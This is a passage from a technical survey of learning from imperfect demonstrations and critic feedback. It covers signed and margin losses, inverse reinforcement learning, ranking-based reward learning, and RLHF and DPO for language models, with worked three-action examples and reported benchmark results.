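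A single bad example can move a model's prediction away from the best action. Beck and colleagues consider a state where the only recorded action is -1, with a score of -1, while the best action is +1. If the network currently predicts -2, training lowers the prediction further, because that increases its distance from -1. A reinforcement learning agent would correct this by trying actions near its current choice and receiving new scores for them. With a fixed recording, training reuses the same bad example in every pass through the data and moves the prediction further from -1 each time, however far away it already is.

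### Losses that have a minimum

The simplest remedy is to multiply negative scores by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the three-action example, the loss then has a minimum only if $\alpha$ is below 0.4, and the minimum is at $(0.4+\alpha)/(0.4-\alpha)$. Setting $\alpha = 0$ discards the bad examples and puts the minimum at exactly +1. Setting $\alpha = 0.2$ puts it at 3, which still overshoots badly.

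Another remedy is to make the push away from a bad action weaken with distance. Beck and colleagues tried raising the squared error to the power of the score. A score of +1 gives the usual squared error, and a score of -1 gives one divided by the squared error, which is very large close to the bad action and almost flat far away. They also proposed multiplying the score by the absolute error, which makes the push equally strong at any distance but works only where positive scores outweigh negative ones.

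A network can also learn to predict the feedback. It takes a state and an action as input and outputs the score the critic would probably give. To act, the system picks the possible action with the highest predicted score. Extra examples of a bad action strengthen the prediction that it will score badly, without pushing any prediction away from that action. The recorded scores have to vary, though, because if every action scored +1, the network could predict +1 for everything, leaving no reason to prefer one action over another.

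Beck later introduced margin losses, which treat the size of a correction as a distance. If the critic's correction has size $|f|$, the model's action should lie roughly that far from the recorded one, in any direction. The loss is zero when the distance between the two actions is between $(1-u)|f|$ and $(1+u)|f|$, where $u$ is an allowance for the critic's uncertainty, and grows outside that range. In the three-action example, the recorded actions -1, 0 and +1 are at distances 2, 1 and 0 from the intended action. An action at distance 2 from -1 must be -3 or +1, and one at distance 1 from 0 must be -1 or +1, so only +1 satisfies both.

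| Loss | Prediction with the lowest loss, three-action example |
|---|---|
| Score times squared error | None |
| The same, negative scores multiplied by 0.2 | 3.00 |
| The same, negative scores multiplied by 0.1 | 1.67 |
| The same, negative scores dropped | 1.00 |
| Score times absolute error | None |
| Squared error to the power of the score | 1.23 |
| Margin, with exact distances | 1.00 |
| Squared error to the corrected action | 1.00 |

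The distances in this example are 1 minus the scores, so the scores contained enough information to find +1. The signed loss failed because it used them badly. However, converting scores into distances requires knowing how the critic's scores fall as actions get worse.

If a model's output range is limited, its output can't grow without bound, but it can still reach the limit of the range. In the example, that limit might happen to be +1. For a car, it would be steering at full lock, even if the critic objected only to a slight drift.

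### The 2019 driving study

Beck and colleagues compared these ideas on their hour of simulated driving, forty minutes of which were deliberately poor. To turn the critic's wheel movements into scores, they first divided the size of each movement by that of the largest. If the critic turned the wheel the same way as the driver, or by no more than about five degrees, the score was 1 minus this scaled size. Otherwise, the score was the negative of the scaled size. A driver who steered back towards the lane too gently therefore still got a positive score. All twenty minutes of good driving scored +1.

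Each network then drove until the car crashed or all four wheels left the road. In a first comparison, the signed squared error did better than both the fading loss and the feedback-predicting network. The fading loss trained properly only when negative scores were cut to a tenth of their value. The feedback-predicting network seemed to base its predictions mainly on the image rather than the steering angle. Nearly all the scores at the edge of the road were negative, except briefly when the driver steered back, so the car's position already predicted most of the feedback.

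The loss with no minimum performed best. Its lack of a minimum probably did little harm because the network's last layer limited its output to between -1 and 1, training lasted only five passes through the data, and a third of the recording had the top score.

For the final comparison, Beck and colleagues trained three networks with the signed loss and three baseline networks, and let each drive eight times. The networks with the signed loss stayed on the road over 1.5 times as long on average, and their results varied less. The baseline networks cloned only the positively scored frames, so they already used the critic's feedback as a filter. The study therefore measured what training on bad examples adds to filtering them out. It had no baseline that cloned the entire hour, including the weaving, which would be needed to measure the value of the feedback as a whole.

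The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With the default settings, the signed loss kept the car on the road for about 6 seconds. Rounding the scores to -1 or +1, which makes the steps larger, raised this to about 30 seconds. Using the original scores with a higher learning rate did even better. Beck and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method before the final comparison.

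At higher learning rates, the networks' error on positively scored frames eventually rose while the training loss kept falling. Beck and colleagues hoped this meant that the networks were predicting better angles than the recorded ones. But the same pattern would appear if the predictions were moving further and further away from the bad examples.

### Corrections from good and bad critics

Beck's 2020 thesis tested the losses on a problem with a known right answer, using the data with random actions and a critic whose target is $\cos(s)$. Some versions of each loss received the whole correction, and others received only its size. Beck averaged the errors over three dataset sizes and repeated the training five times.

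| Loss | Use of the correction's size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | Sets the required distance, or the tolerance around the corrected action | Best overall, with or without the direction |
| Inverse weighting | Divides the squared error by it | Much better than plain cloning if the direction is unknown |
| Filter | Drops examples with large corrections | Surprisingly good for a method that discards so much |
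| Feedback-predicting network | Learns to predict it, then picks the action with the smallest predicted correction | Similar to other losses without the direction, worse than all losses with it |
| Plain cloning | None | Unrelated to the critic's wishes |

The critic was error-free, noisy or biased. With enough data, cloning the corrected actions averages out the noisy critic's random errors. The biased critic always aimed too high, by 0.4 times the distance between the recorded action and the intended one. For random actions between -1 and 1, the average distance from an intended action $c$ is $(1+c^2)/2$. A clone of the corrected actions would therefore end up 0.2 too high where the intended action is 0, and 0.4 too high where it is 1 or -1, however much data it had.

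Losses that give more weight to small corrections can reduce this bias, because the error is small when the recorded action was nearly right. Inverse weighting compared best with the other losses when the critic was biased, although Beck had designed it for noise. With the noisy critic, it did worse than cloning the corrected actions. Beck attributes this to the size of a noisy correction being a poor measure of the true distance. A bad action can receive a tiny correction by chance, and inverse weighting then gives that action a very large weight.

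The margin losses performed best with every kind of critic, but the test favoured them because they are based on the assumption that larger corrections are less reliable, which was true of the feedback Beck generated. Real critics' errors may not follow this pattern.

A test on the driving data was inconclusive. Nobody knew the right steering angle for each frame, so Beck measured how well the networks predicted the recorded angle on frames with small corrections, where the driver had been nearly right. Most of those frames showed ordinary driving, and few showed recoveries from the edge of the road. Inverse weighting did best on them but worse over all frames. The feedback-predicting network was far worse than the others on both measures, perhaps because an hour of noisy feedback was too little to learn from.

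*From Action Labels to Sets* develops a similar idea for robots that receive corrections while they act. Suppose the robot outputs -1 and a person signals "further right" without indicating how far. Older methods convert this into an exact target a small step away, such as -0.8. Once the robot has learned to output 0, training on that target moves its output back toward -0.8, so these methods often have to discard old corrections. The paper's method, CLIC, accepts every action closer to -0.8 than to -1, meaning any action above -0.9. The old correction therefore remains valid as the robot improves, and later corrections narrow the range.

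If the person gives a complete action, CLIC accepts a region around it that grows with the size of the correction, much like Beck's margin. In a state with many corrections, the accepted region shrinks to only good actions if the robot keeps trying actions from that region, the person has some chance of correcting each bad one, and every correction leaves at least one good action inside. In simulations and on real robots, CLIC was competitive with other methods when the feedback was accurate and considerably more robust when it was noisy.

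### Wrong answers from language models

The loss can also run away in models that output probabilities. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *RIFT* that multiplying the log-likelihood loss by a negative score gives a loss with no lower limit. As the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity and the gradient explodes. They instead penalise the probability itself, which can't fall below zero. Correct answers get a score of +1 and wrong ones -0.2. A small Qwen model for mathematics averaged 37.0% on seven benchmarks with this method, against 25.6% after fine-tuning on correct answers alone. In five other comparisons the advantage was about 2 to 4 percentage points. The two methods used different learning rates, so the difference may not come entirely from using wrong answers.

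Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to get a target from wrong answers. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from a model that generates its own answers. Let $p$ be the model's original distribution over answers and $c$ the share that are correct. Then

$$p(y) = c\,p^+(y) + (1-c)\,p^-(y),$$

where $p^+$ is the distribution of its correct answers and $p^-$ that of its wrong ones. If $q$ is the model's current estimate of $p^+$, the matching estimate of $p^-$ is $(p - cq)/(1-c)$, and training can fit this second estimate to the wrong answers. In the three-action example, suppose only +1 counts as correct. The wrong answers are then -1 in 62.5% of cases and 0 in 37.5%. The estimate matches these figures only if $q$ gives no probability to -1 or 0, which leaves +1. The wrong answers determine the right one because the model's original probabilities and success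 rate are known. A recording of somebody else's actions doesn't include the probabilities.

A model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51.7% on six mathematics benchmarks with this method and 48.3% when trained on correct answers alone. The figures for a 32-billion-parameter model were 59.2% and 52.8%. Correct answers still accounted for about 80% of the larger model's best improvement, and penalising mistakes too heavily made the results worse.

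*GuidanceNFT* (2026) describes a version for image generators, which output numbers and train with squared error. The loss trains the model so that its prediction matches the good examples and the reflection of that prediction around the old model's prediction matches the bad ones. Because every squared error has a positive weight, the loss always has a minimum. The minimum is at 0.31 in the three-action example, with the scores rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1 and the actor's average of -0.3 as the old prediction.

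A model can even improve by learning only from its wrong answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen models only to make their own wrong answers less likely. Both became more likely to solve a problem at least once in $k$ attempts, for every $k$ up to 256. Training only on correct answers improved success on the first attempt but reduced it over many attempts, because the answers became less varied. Training against mistakes shifts probability to answers the model was already likely to give, and these often include a good one if the model has learned a lot of mathematics.

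A solution with a wrong final answer can also contain good reasoning. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 19,000 solutions with wrong final answers. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the fine-tuned model scored almost 32 percentage points higher than the standard instruction-following version of the same model, but lower than a model trained on correct solutions. Penalising an entire wrong solution therefore also discourages its useful steps.

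### Feedback Manipulation Regularization

*Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, by Poole and Lee, also uses a penalty proportional to probability, but for tasks with many decisions in a row. It adds a term to the loss of any imitation algorithm. For cloning, the sum is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\log}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,\log\tau(s,a).$$

The critic's feedback determines the factor $\tau$. If the critic disapproved of the recorded action, $\tau$ is 10 for that action and 1 for all others. If the critic approved, $\tau$ is 10 for every action except the recorded one. Without feedback, $\tau$ is 1 everywhere and the term disappears. Repeated feedback in quick succession makes $\tau$ larger. With $\alpha = 1$, a single disapproval adds 2.3 times the action's probability to the loss, since $\log 10 \approx 2.3$.

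In the three-action example, where a score of 0 counts as no feedback, this changes the clone's probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.24, 0.33 and 0.43. The average score rises from -0.3 to +0.19. It stays below +1 because the cloning loss still trains the model to reproduce every recorded action, including those the critic scored negatively. With $\alpha = 10$, the average would be +0.88.

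Poole and Lee tested the method on five simulated tasks. In two, an agent had to reach a goal by a particular route, either through the middle (PathM) or along the right and bottom edges (PathBB). In the others, a swimmer, a hopper and a walker had to stay below a speed limit. Misalignment is the share of steps that broke these rules. Each task had 50 aligned demonstrations and 50 imperfect ones, but some tests used only 25 or 10 aligned demonstrations.

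For the routes, people recorded all the demonstrations. The imperfect ones circled the goal without reaching it. A person watched these recordings and pressed a key to mark good or bad behaviour, and each press applied to the preceding 600 milliseconds. For the speed limits, software agents supplied the demonstrations, and a program gave only negative feedback. The table shows results for cloning trained on 25 aligned and 50 imperfect demonstrations. Overlap is how closely the imperfect demonstrations resemble the aligned behaviour.

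| Task | Overlap | Success or return, no feedback | Success or return, with feedback | Misalignment, no feedback | Misalignment, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | High | 37% | 88% | 42% | 10% |
| PathBB | Low | 34% | 65% | 39% | 20% |
| Swimmer | High | 0.95 | 0.95 | 18% | 3% |
| Hopper | Low | 1.26 | 1.05 | 51% | 20% |
| Walker | Medium | 0.99 | 0.79 | 42% | 21% |

A return of 1 matches the aligned demonstrations. The hopper without feedback earned more than 1 because it broke the speed limit. The method also helped three other imitation algorithms, including ReCOIL, which is designed for data of mixed quality. Misalignment fell most for the swimmer, by 98%, though some algorithms had broken the limit there in only a few per cent of steps to begin with.

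Most of the benefit came from negative feedback. When Poole and Lee removed the positive feedback from the two route tasks, success rates with ReCOIL changed by less than four percentage points. They suggest that disapproval matters most where an imperfect demonstration leaves the right path. The aligned demonstrations also help explain the result, because they already show what to do instead. Positive feedback on those demonstrations did help the walker, which has 729 possible actions, so ruling out one still leaves 728 to choose from.

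Using the feedback as a reward worked less well. On PathM with 10 aligned demonstrations, an algorithm closely related to ReCOIL that treated the scores as rewards reached the goal 52% of the time. ReCOIL reached it 86% of the time without any feedback and 95% of the time with the new term.

The gains were smaller where the imperfect demonstrations had little in common with the aligned path. Few of them followed the route along the edges, for example, so the critic had little good behaviour to approve and mostly disapproved of irrelevant movements. Poole and Lee also tested whether the imperfect data were worth using, by comparing behavioural cloning on 10 aligned demonstrations alone with ReCOIL plus feedback, which also had the 50 imperfect ones.

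| Task | Success or return, clone of 10 aligned | Success or return, all 60 with feedback | Misalignment, clone of 10 aligned | Misalignment, all 60 with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathM | 71% | 95% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| PathBB | 85% | 71% | 6.8% | 9.7% |
| Swimmer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| Hopper | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Walker | 0.94 | 0.69 | 7.1% | 16.5% |

The imperfect data and the feedback clearly helped only on PathM. On PathBB and the walker task, a developer would have done better to discard the imperfect demonstrations and use plain cloning. The large reductions in misalignment are relative to algorithms that had to learn from the same mixture without feedback. They show that the feedback repairs much of the damage done by bad demonstrations, but not that bad demonstrations are worth adding. Choosing ten aligned demonstrations also takes much less work than scoring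 fifty recordings.

### Written critiques

A written critique can combine a score with a correction. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used critiques with three parts: how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change. A program with hand-written rules produced the critiques from measurements such as the distance to an object, so no person had to comment on individual actions.

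Training has two stages. First, a small language model, the captioner, learns to predict the critique from the state and the action, using both expert and imperfect demonstrations. The policy then learns from the expert demonstrations with the loss

$$\big(a^E - x\big)^2 + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; \ell(s,x) - \ell(s,a^E)\big),$$

where $a^E$ is the expert's action, $x$ the policy's action, and $\ell$ the captioner's loss when it predicts the critique of the expert's action. The second term is positive if the expert's critique would fit the policy's action less well than it fits the expert's. Suppose the expert's critique is "the gripper is moving towards the lid". An action that moves away from the lid makes this text less likely, and the gradient through the captioner indicates how to change the action. The imperfect demonstrations affect the policy only by teaching the captioner to tell good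 actions from bad ones.

Compared with cloning the expert data, using critiques raised the success rate from 54.8% to 80.4% for putting a lid on a box and from 34.4% to 47.2% for pushing two blocks to their targets. The gains were under one percentage point for parking a car, inserting a peg and moving a ball. On the block task, a diffusion policy reached 83.6% without critiques and 88.0% with them, so the choice of model mattered more there than the critiques.

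Yang and colleagues also tested how much the wording of the critiques mattered. On the box task, the success rate was 63.6% when they reduced each critique to a single number. It was 82.0% when they used three category labels instead of sentences, slightly higher than with the full text. The benefit on this task therefore came from separating progress, quality and direction, and ordinary language added nothing measurable. On the block task, the full text did better than the labels, with 47.2% success against 40.4%.

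The critiques had to be accurate to help. When Yang and colleagues shuffled them among the demonstrations, success on the box task was 55.6%, about the same as without critiques. Success was 55.2% with critiques written by o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025. These critiques agreed with the rule-based critiques on the quality of the action 46.1% of the time, and on how the movement should change only 18.8% of the time. With a larger captioner, success using o4-mini's critiques rose to 61.6%.

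## Inferring a reward from behaviour and from judgments

The losses so far train the policy directly on recorded actions. Other methods first learn a reward function, then train a policy to maximise it. A reward function can score actions that nobody recorded, so the policy may take actions the actor never took. How much the critic likes those actions depends on whether the reward was learned from the actor's behaviour or from the critic's judgments.

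### Learning a reward from demonstrations

IRL starts from the actor's behaviour. Most versions repeat four steps:

1. Propose a reward function.
2. Find the policy that this reward would produce.
3. Compare that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Raise the reward for whatever the actor did more often than the policy, lower it for whatever the actor did less often, and go back to step 2.

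The second step takes a lot of computation because it is itself a reinforcement learning problem. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, note that it can take hours or days when the learner sees only images, and a careful search has to try many rewards.

Many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations, so the learner needs a rule for choosing between them. Maximum-entropy IRL describes each state and action by features $\phi(s,a)$, such as the car's distance from the middle of the lane. Among all policies whose average features match the actor's, it picks the most random one:

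$$\max_\pi \; \mathcal{H}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\phi(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{actor}}[\phi(s,a)],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, this is equivalent to finding the weights that make the demonstrations most probable, as Zeng and colleagues explain. For a single decision, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$. The gradient for $\theta$ is the actor's average features minus the policy's, which is exactly the adjustment in step 4.

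In the three-action example, let each action have its own reward, starting at zero. The first policy then takes each action a third of the time. The actor took -1 half the time, so after one gradient step of size 1 the reward for -1 is +0.17, while the rewards for 0 and +1 are -0.03 and -0.13. The new probabilities are 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The loop stops when the probabilities match the actor's frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At that point the rewards are log 0.5, log 0.3 and log 0.2, or -0.69, -1.20 and -1.61, apart from an added constant that doesn't affect the policy.

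In longer tasks, the probability of an action must also reflect the rewards that follow it. The learner therefore has to find out where its actions lead, either from a model of the environment or by trying them. This is the main practical difference from cloning, which needs only the log. It also lets the learner practise in states the demonstrations don't cover. Suppose it infers from good driving that the middle of the lane has a high reward. It could then learn in a simulator to steer back from the edge of the road, even if the demonstrations never show a driver doing so.

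Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. It trains a classifier $D$ to estimate the probability that a state and action came from the learner rather than the actor, while the learner tries to make its behaviour indistinguishable from the actor's:

$$\min_\pi \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{actor}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\pi).$$

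The reward for an action is $-\log D$, and it changes as the learner improves. If the learner in the three-action example takes each action equally often, the best classifier outputs 0.40 for -1, 0.53 for 0 and 0.63 for +1. The learner therefore gets the highest reward for -1 and shifts towards it. If we ignore the small bonus for randomness, training settles where the learner's probabilities equal the actor's and the classifier outputs 0.5 for every action.

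GAIL needs many attempts in the environment, and its adversarial training can be unstable. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, add that starting from a cloned policy helps less than one might expect, because training against an inaccurate early reward can undo what the policy learned by cloning.

The environment can be hard to supply when it includes people. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), from DeepMind, trained agents to follow instructions and answer questions in a virtual playroom, using 610,608 recorded episodes in which one person set a task for another. Practising with real people would have been impractical, so a second trained agent played the human's role. Ideas from IRL helped make the agents' interactions more like those between people. In tests that included human evaluation, agents trained with this interactive practice and some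 additional losses did better than agents trained only by supervised learning of actions.

### IRL also leaves out the critic

The people in the playroom were trying to cooperate, so matching their behaviour was a reasonable goal. IRL from demonstrations uses the same states and actions as cloning, plus information about how the environment works, but it does not use the critic's judgments. The inferred reward would therefore stay the same if a second critic with opposite wishes scored the same recording.

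In the three-action example, the inferred reward ranks the actions in the opposite order to the critic, because the actor took the worst action most often. The harm depends on how strongly the learner maximises this reward. The maximum-entropy policy reproduces the actor's probabilities and averages -0.3 from the critic, the same as the clone. A learner that fully maximises the inferred reward always takes the worst action and scores -1, which is worse than the clone does without inferring a reward.

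Watson and colleagues make the link between the two methods explicit. They first train a clone $q$ and then define the reward as

$$r(s,a) = \alpha\,\log\frac{q(a|s)}{p(a|s)},$$

where $p$ is a default policy, for example one that picks actions at random, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. Ideally, the reward is positive for recorded actions, negative for other actions in familiar states, and zero in unfamiliar states. A learner that strays from the demonstrations therefore has a reason to return to them. They then train the policy on this reward with a temperature below $\alpha$, which makes it favour the clone's preferred actions more strongly than the clone does. This can improve on the clone of a good but inconsistent expert. With the actor in the three-action example, a lower temperature would make the policy worse, as it does for the clone.

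### Why behaviour does not determine the reward

Even someone who cares only about the actor's wishes can't infer them from behaviour alone. Ng and Russell, who set out the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem in 2000, pointed out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstration.

Reward shaping produces many less trivial alternatives. Take any function $\Psi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward to

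$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\Psi(s')] - \Psi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over an episode, each state's $\Psi$ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure. If $\Psi$ is zero in every final state, only $-\Psi$ of the first state remains, and the policy has no influence on that. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

The choice between such rewards matters when the environment changes. A reward for reaching a destination and a suitably shaped reward for each correct turn can produce the same route. If the road layout changes, the destination reward still describes the goal, but the turn reward may favour turns that lead away from it. According to Watson and colleagues, an entropy-regularised method can infer the true reward accurately only if it has demonstrations from two environments, or from one environment with two different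 discount factors, which set how much less later rewards count. People teaching a single robot a task rarely have either kind of data.

IRL methods also have to assume something about how the actor's wishes produce actions. Bayesian IRL, which estimates a probability for each candidate reward, uses the model

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\,Q^*(s,b))},$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of taking the action and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the actor picks better actions. For a single decision, this makes the inferred reward $\log p(a)/\beta$ plus a constant. With $\beta = 2$ the differences between the rewards are half as large as with $\beta = 1$, and both values fit the three-action recording perfectly.

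A value of $\beta = -1$ fits equally well. It describes an actor who tends to choose worse actions, and gives rewards of 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, with +1 ranked first, in agreement with the critic. Brown and colleagues, like most researchers, allow only values of zero or more. This restriction is usually sensible, but it assumes something about the actor that the recording can't confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners covers the general case.

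| Method | Assumption about the actor | Needed besides demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian IRL | Better actions are more likely, to a degree set by β | The values of the best policy for each candidate reward |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Higher-reward behaviour is more likely, and the behaviour is otherwise as random as possible | The environment or a model of it |
| GAIL | All of the actor's behaviour is worth matching | Many attempts in the environment |
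| Coherent soft imitation learning | The actor's frequent actions are the good ones | More data, or attempts in the environment, to improve on the clone |

### Rewards from scores and failures

A critic's judgments can replace these assumptions. The simplest approach is to train a network to predict the critic's feedback, as in the 2019 driving study, and use its output as the reward. In the three-action example, this gives rewards of -1, 0 and +1, whatever the actor's probabilities were. Those probabilities then affect only how many examples of each action the training data contains.

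When the critic scores entire attempts, the learner also has to work out which decisions contributed to the score. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, developed methods for hospital records and tutoring software, where trial and error may be unsafe or impractical. One method spreads each attempt's rank over its decisions. It gives more weight to decisions on which experts and non-experts differ, and learns a reward that is higher for successful attempts than for failed ones. On three clinical datasets and one from a tutoring system, it did better than earlier methods, including Islam's previous one. That earlier work had found that adding imperfect attempts improved the learned policy when they were ranked but made it worse when they were not.

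### How rankings let a learner surpass its demonstrators

Rankings are often easier to give than scores. The usual way to learn from them is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the critic prefers attempt $j$ to attempt $i$ depends on the difference in their total rewards:

$$P(j \succ i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(j)}}{e^{\beta R(i)} + e^{\beta R(j)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ describes how consistent the critic is, so the method makes an assumption about the critic instead of the actor. Fitting the reward is an ordinary classification problem. The learner adds up the predicted reward of each recorded attempt and checks whether the preferred one has the higher total. Fitting requires no new attempts in the environment, although training a policy on the fitted reward usually does.

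T-REX, introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. Suppose three recordings show a simulated robot running one, two and three metres, and the critic ranks the longer runs higher. A reward for forward speed explains this ranking, and a policy that maximises that reward may run ten metres, much farther than any demonstration. The demonstrations can all be poor, as long as the differences between them show what would be better.

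Inferring a reward can raise the probability of an action the actor never took, which filtering and weighting can't do. Even if the three-action recording contained only -1 and 0, a learner that is told the critic prefers 0 to -1, and models the reward as proportional to the action, will choose +1.

On two of three simulated locomotion tasks, a running cheetah and a one-legged hopper, T-REX's policies performed significantly better than the demonstrations they learned from, at every stage of demonstrator skill. The study also compared T-REX with GAIL, which was trained on all the demonstrations without their ranking, and with a form of behavioural cloning that used the ranking only to choose the best demonstration to train on.

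The same reasoning can also mislead a learner. If actions in the example could go up to +5, a reward proportional to the action would be highest at +5, even if the critic wanted +1 and disliked anything beyond it. A comparison between -1 and 0 does not show where the critic's preference reverses. Extrapolation works on running tasks because faster is usually better, even well beyond the recorded speeds. It fails when a quality is good only up to a point, or when the better demonstrations share an irrelevant feature, such as the same starting position, and the reward model learns to reward that feature instead.

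One safeguard is to look at many rewards that fit the rankings instead of only the best-fitting one. Brown and colleagues did this with Bayesian REX, which learns features from ranked recordings of Atari games and then estimates a distribution over the weights on those features. It can generate 100,000 plausible rewards in five minutes on a laptop, because it doesn't have to run reinforcement learning again for each one. If these rewards give a policy very different scores, the rankings don't justify much confidence in it. Brown and colleagues use the spread of scores to calculate a level of performance that the policy very probably reaches. This calculation also helps to detect policies that exploit errors in the reward, a problem that grows as a learner optimises harder.

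D-REX, a successor to T-REX from the same year, generates its own rankings. It adds increasing amounts of random noise to a clone of the demonstrations and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse. This removes the need for a critic but brings back the assumption that the actor does better than chance. In the three-action example, random choice averages 0 and the clone averages -0.3, so adding noise improves the score and D-REX would rank the behaviours in reverse order.

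### Reward models for language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train language models on human judgments, applies the same ranking loss to answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then generates new answers and is trained to increase their scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, usually one already trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reasons Zeng and colleagues give for adding this stage are that comparisons are typically cheaper to collect than written example answers, and that the reward model can guide the language model to better answers than those in the examples.

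*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine their rewards only up to a constant for that prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged. The constant doesn't matter when the model trains on differences between answers to the same prompt. But a developer who filters a dataset with a single reward threshold may keep bad answers to one prompt and discard good answers to another.

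The best policy for the penalised reward has the same form as exponential weighting, with the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the actor's place. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses that formula in reverse. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is the factor that makes the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. DPO can therefore substitute the log-ratio for the reward in the ranking loss and train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or newly generated answers.

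Both routes give the same result in the three-action example if the critic's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model with rewards -1, 0 and +1. With the actor's policy as the reference and $\beta = 1$, the best policy has probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Its log-ratios to the reference are -1.03, -0.03 and 0.97, each equal to the critic's reward minus 0.03.

### Is checking simpler than producing?

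Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a separate reward model adds nothing under ideal conditions. If the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards and the optimisation is exact, RLHF has the same solution as training the policy directly on the judgments. The answers that the model generates during RLHF add no information about the critic, because the reward model labels them and it learned about the critic only from the original comparisons.

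In practice, the two-stage method often works better. Swamy and colleagues reproduced this with Pythia language models that learned to write summaries from human comparisons. They used DPO for both methods, so the difference couldn't come from the optimiser. The direct version trained on the human comparisons. The two-stage version generated 25 summaries per text, scored them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher across a range of dataset sizes. A round of two-stage training also improved a model that had already been trained directly, without new human judgments.

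Swamy and colleagues then tested several possible explanations:

- **More training examples.** Nearly tripling the number of examples labelled by the reward model barely changed the result.
- **More varied data.** The second round still helped when all the original comparisons were between summaries from a single model.
- **Better generalisation by reward models.** Separate reward models did choose better among new summaries than rewards calculated from a policy's probabilities. But they were already more accurate on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so this only raised the question of why they learned better.

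Their preferred explanation is that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn in every square. If neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, the comparisons may be enough to find a good reward model but too few to find a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward. With unlimited comparisons, this advantage should disappear.

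The explanation predicts no benefit when checking is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes them much easier to produce, and the second stage improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. They then scored normal summaries by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. To check a summary by this standard, a model would effectively have to know the human-written one, which it could then copy. The second stage brought no improvement in this test.

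These results fit the prediction but could have other explanations. Two-word summaries may leave any method little room for improvement. In the word-matching test, another round of direct training raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit. But a reward model without access to the human-written summary can't predict the score well, and an inaccurate reward model wouldn't help even if good summaries were very hard to produce. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose between its summaries almost as well as full-sized ones, which supports the prediction more directly.

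Every policy trained with DPO also defines a reward through its log-ratios, and this implicit reward is often less accurate than a separate reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge a related explanation, that accuracy suffers because the same model has to produce answers as well as judge them. They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. A policy trained on comparisons told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the separate reward model's 98.0%, yet it didn't produce a single valid route.

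This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed, not how high it is. If the probability of correct answers rises from one in a billion to a hundred in a billion, they get a high reward but are still almost never sampled. Razin and colleagues instead attribute the implicit reward's weakness to its sensitivity to wording. They trained both kinds of reward to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, then paraphrased the answers. The separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit one was right only about 2% of the time. Implicit rewards did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics. So a separate reward model can have an advantage even if learning to check answers never requires learning to produce them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation accounts for the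 gap in the summary task.

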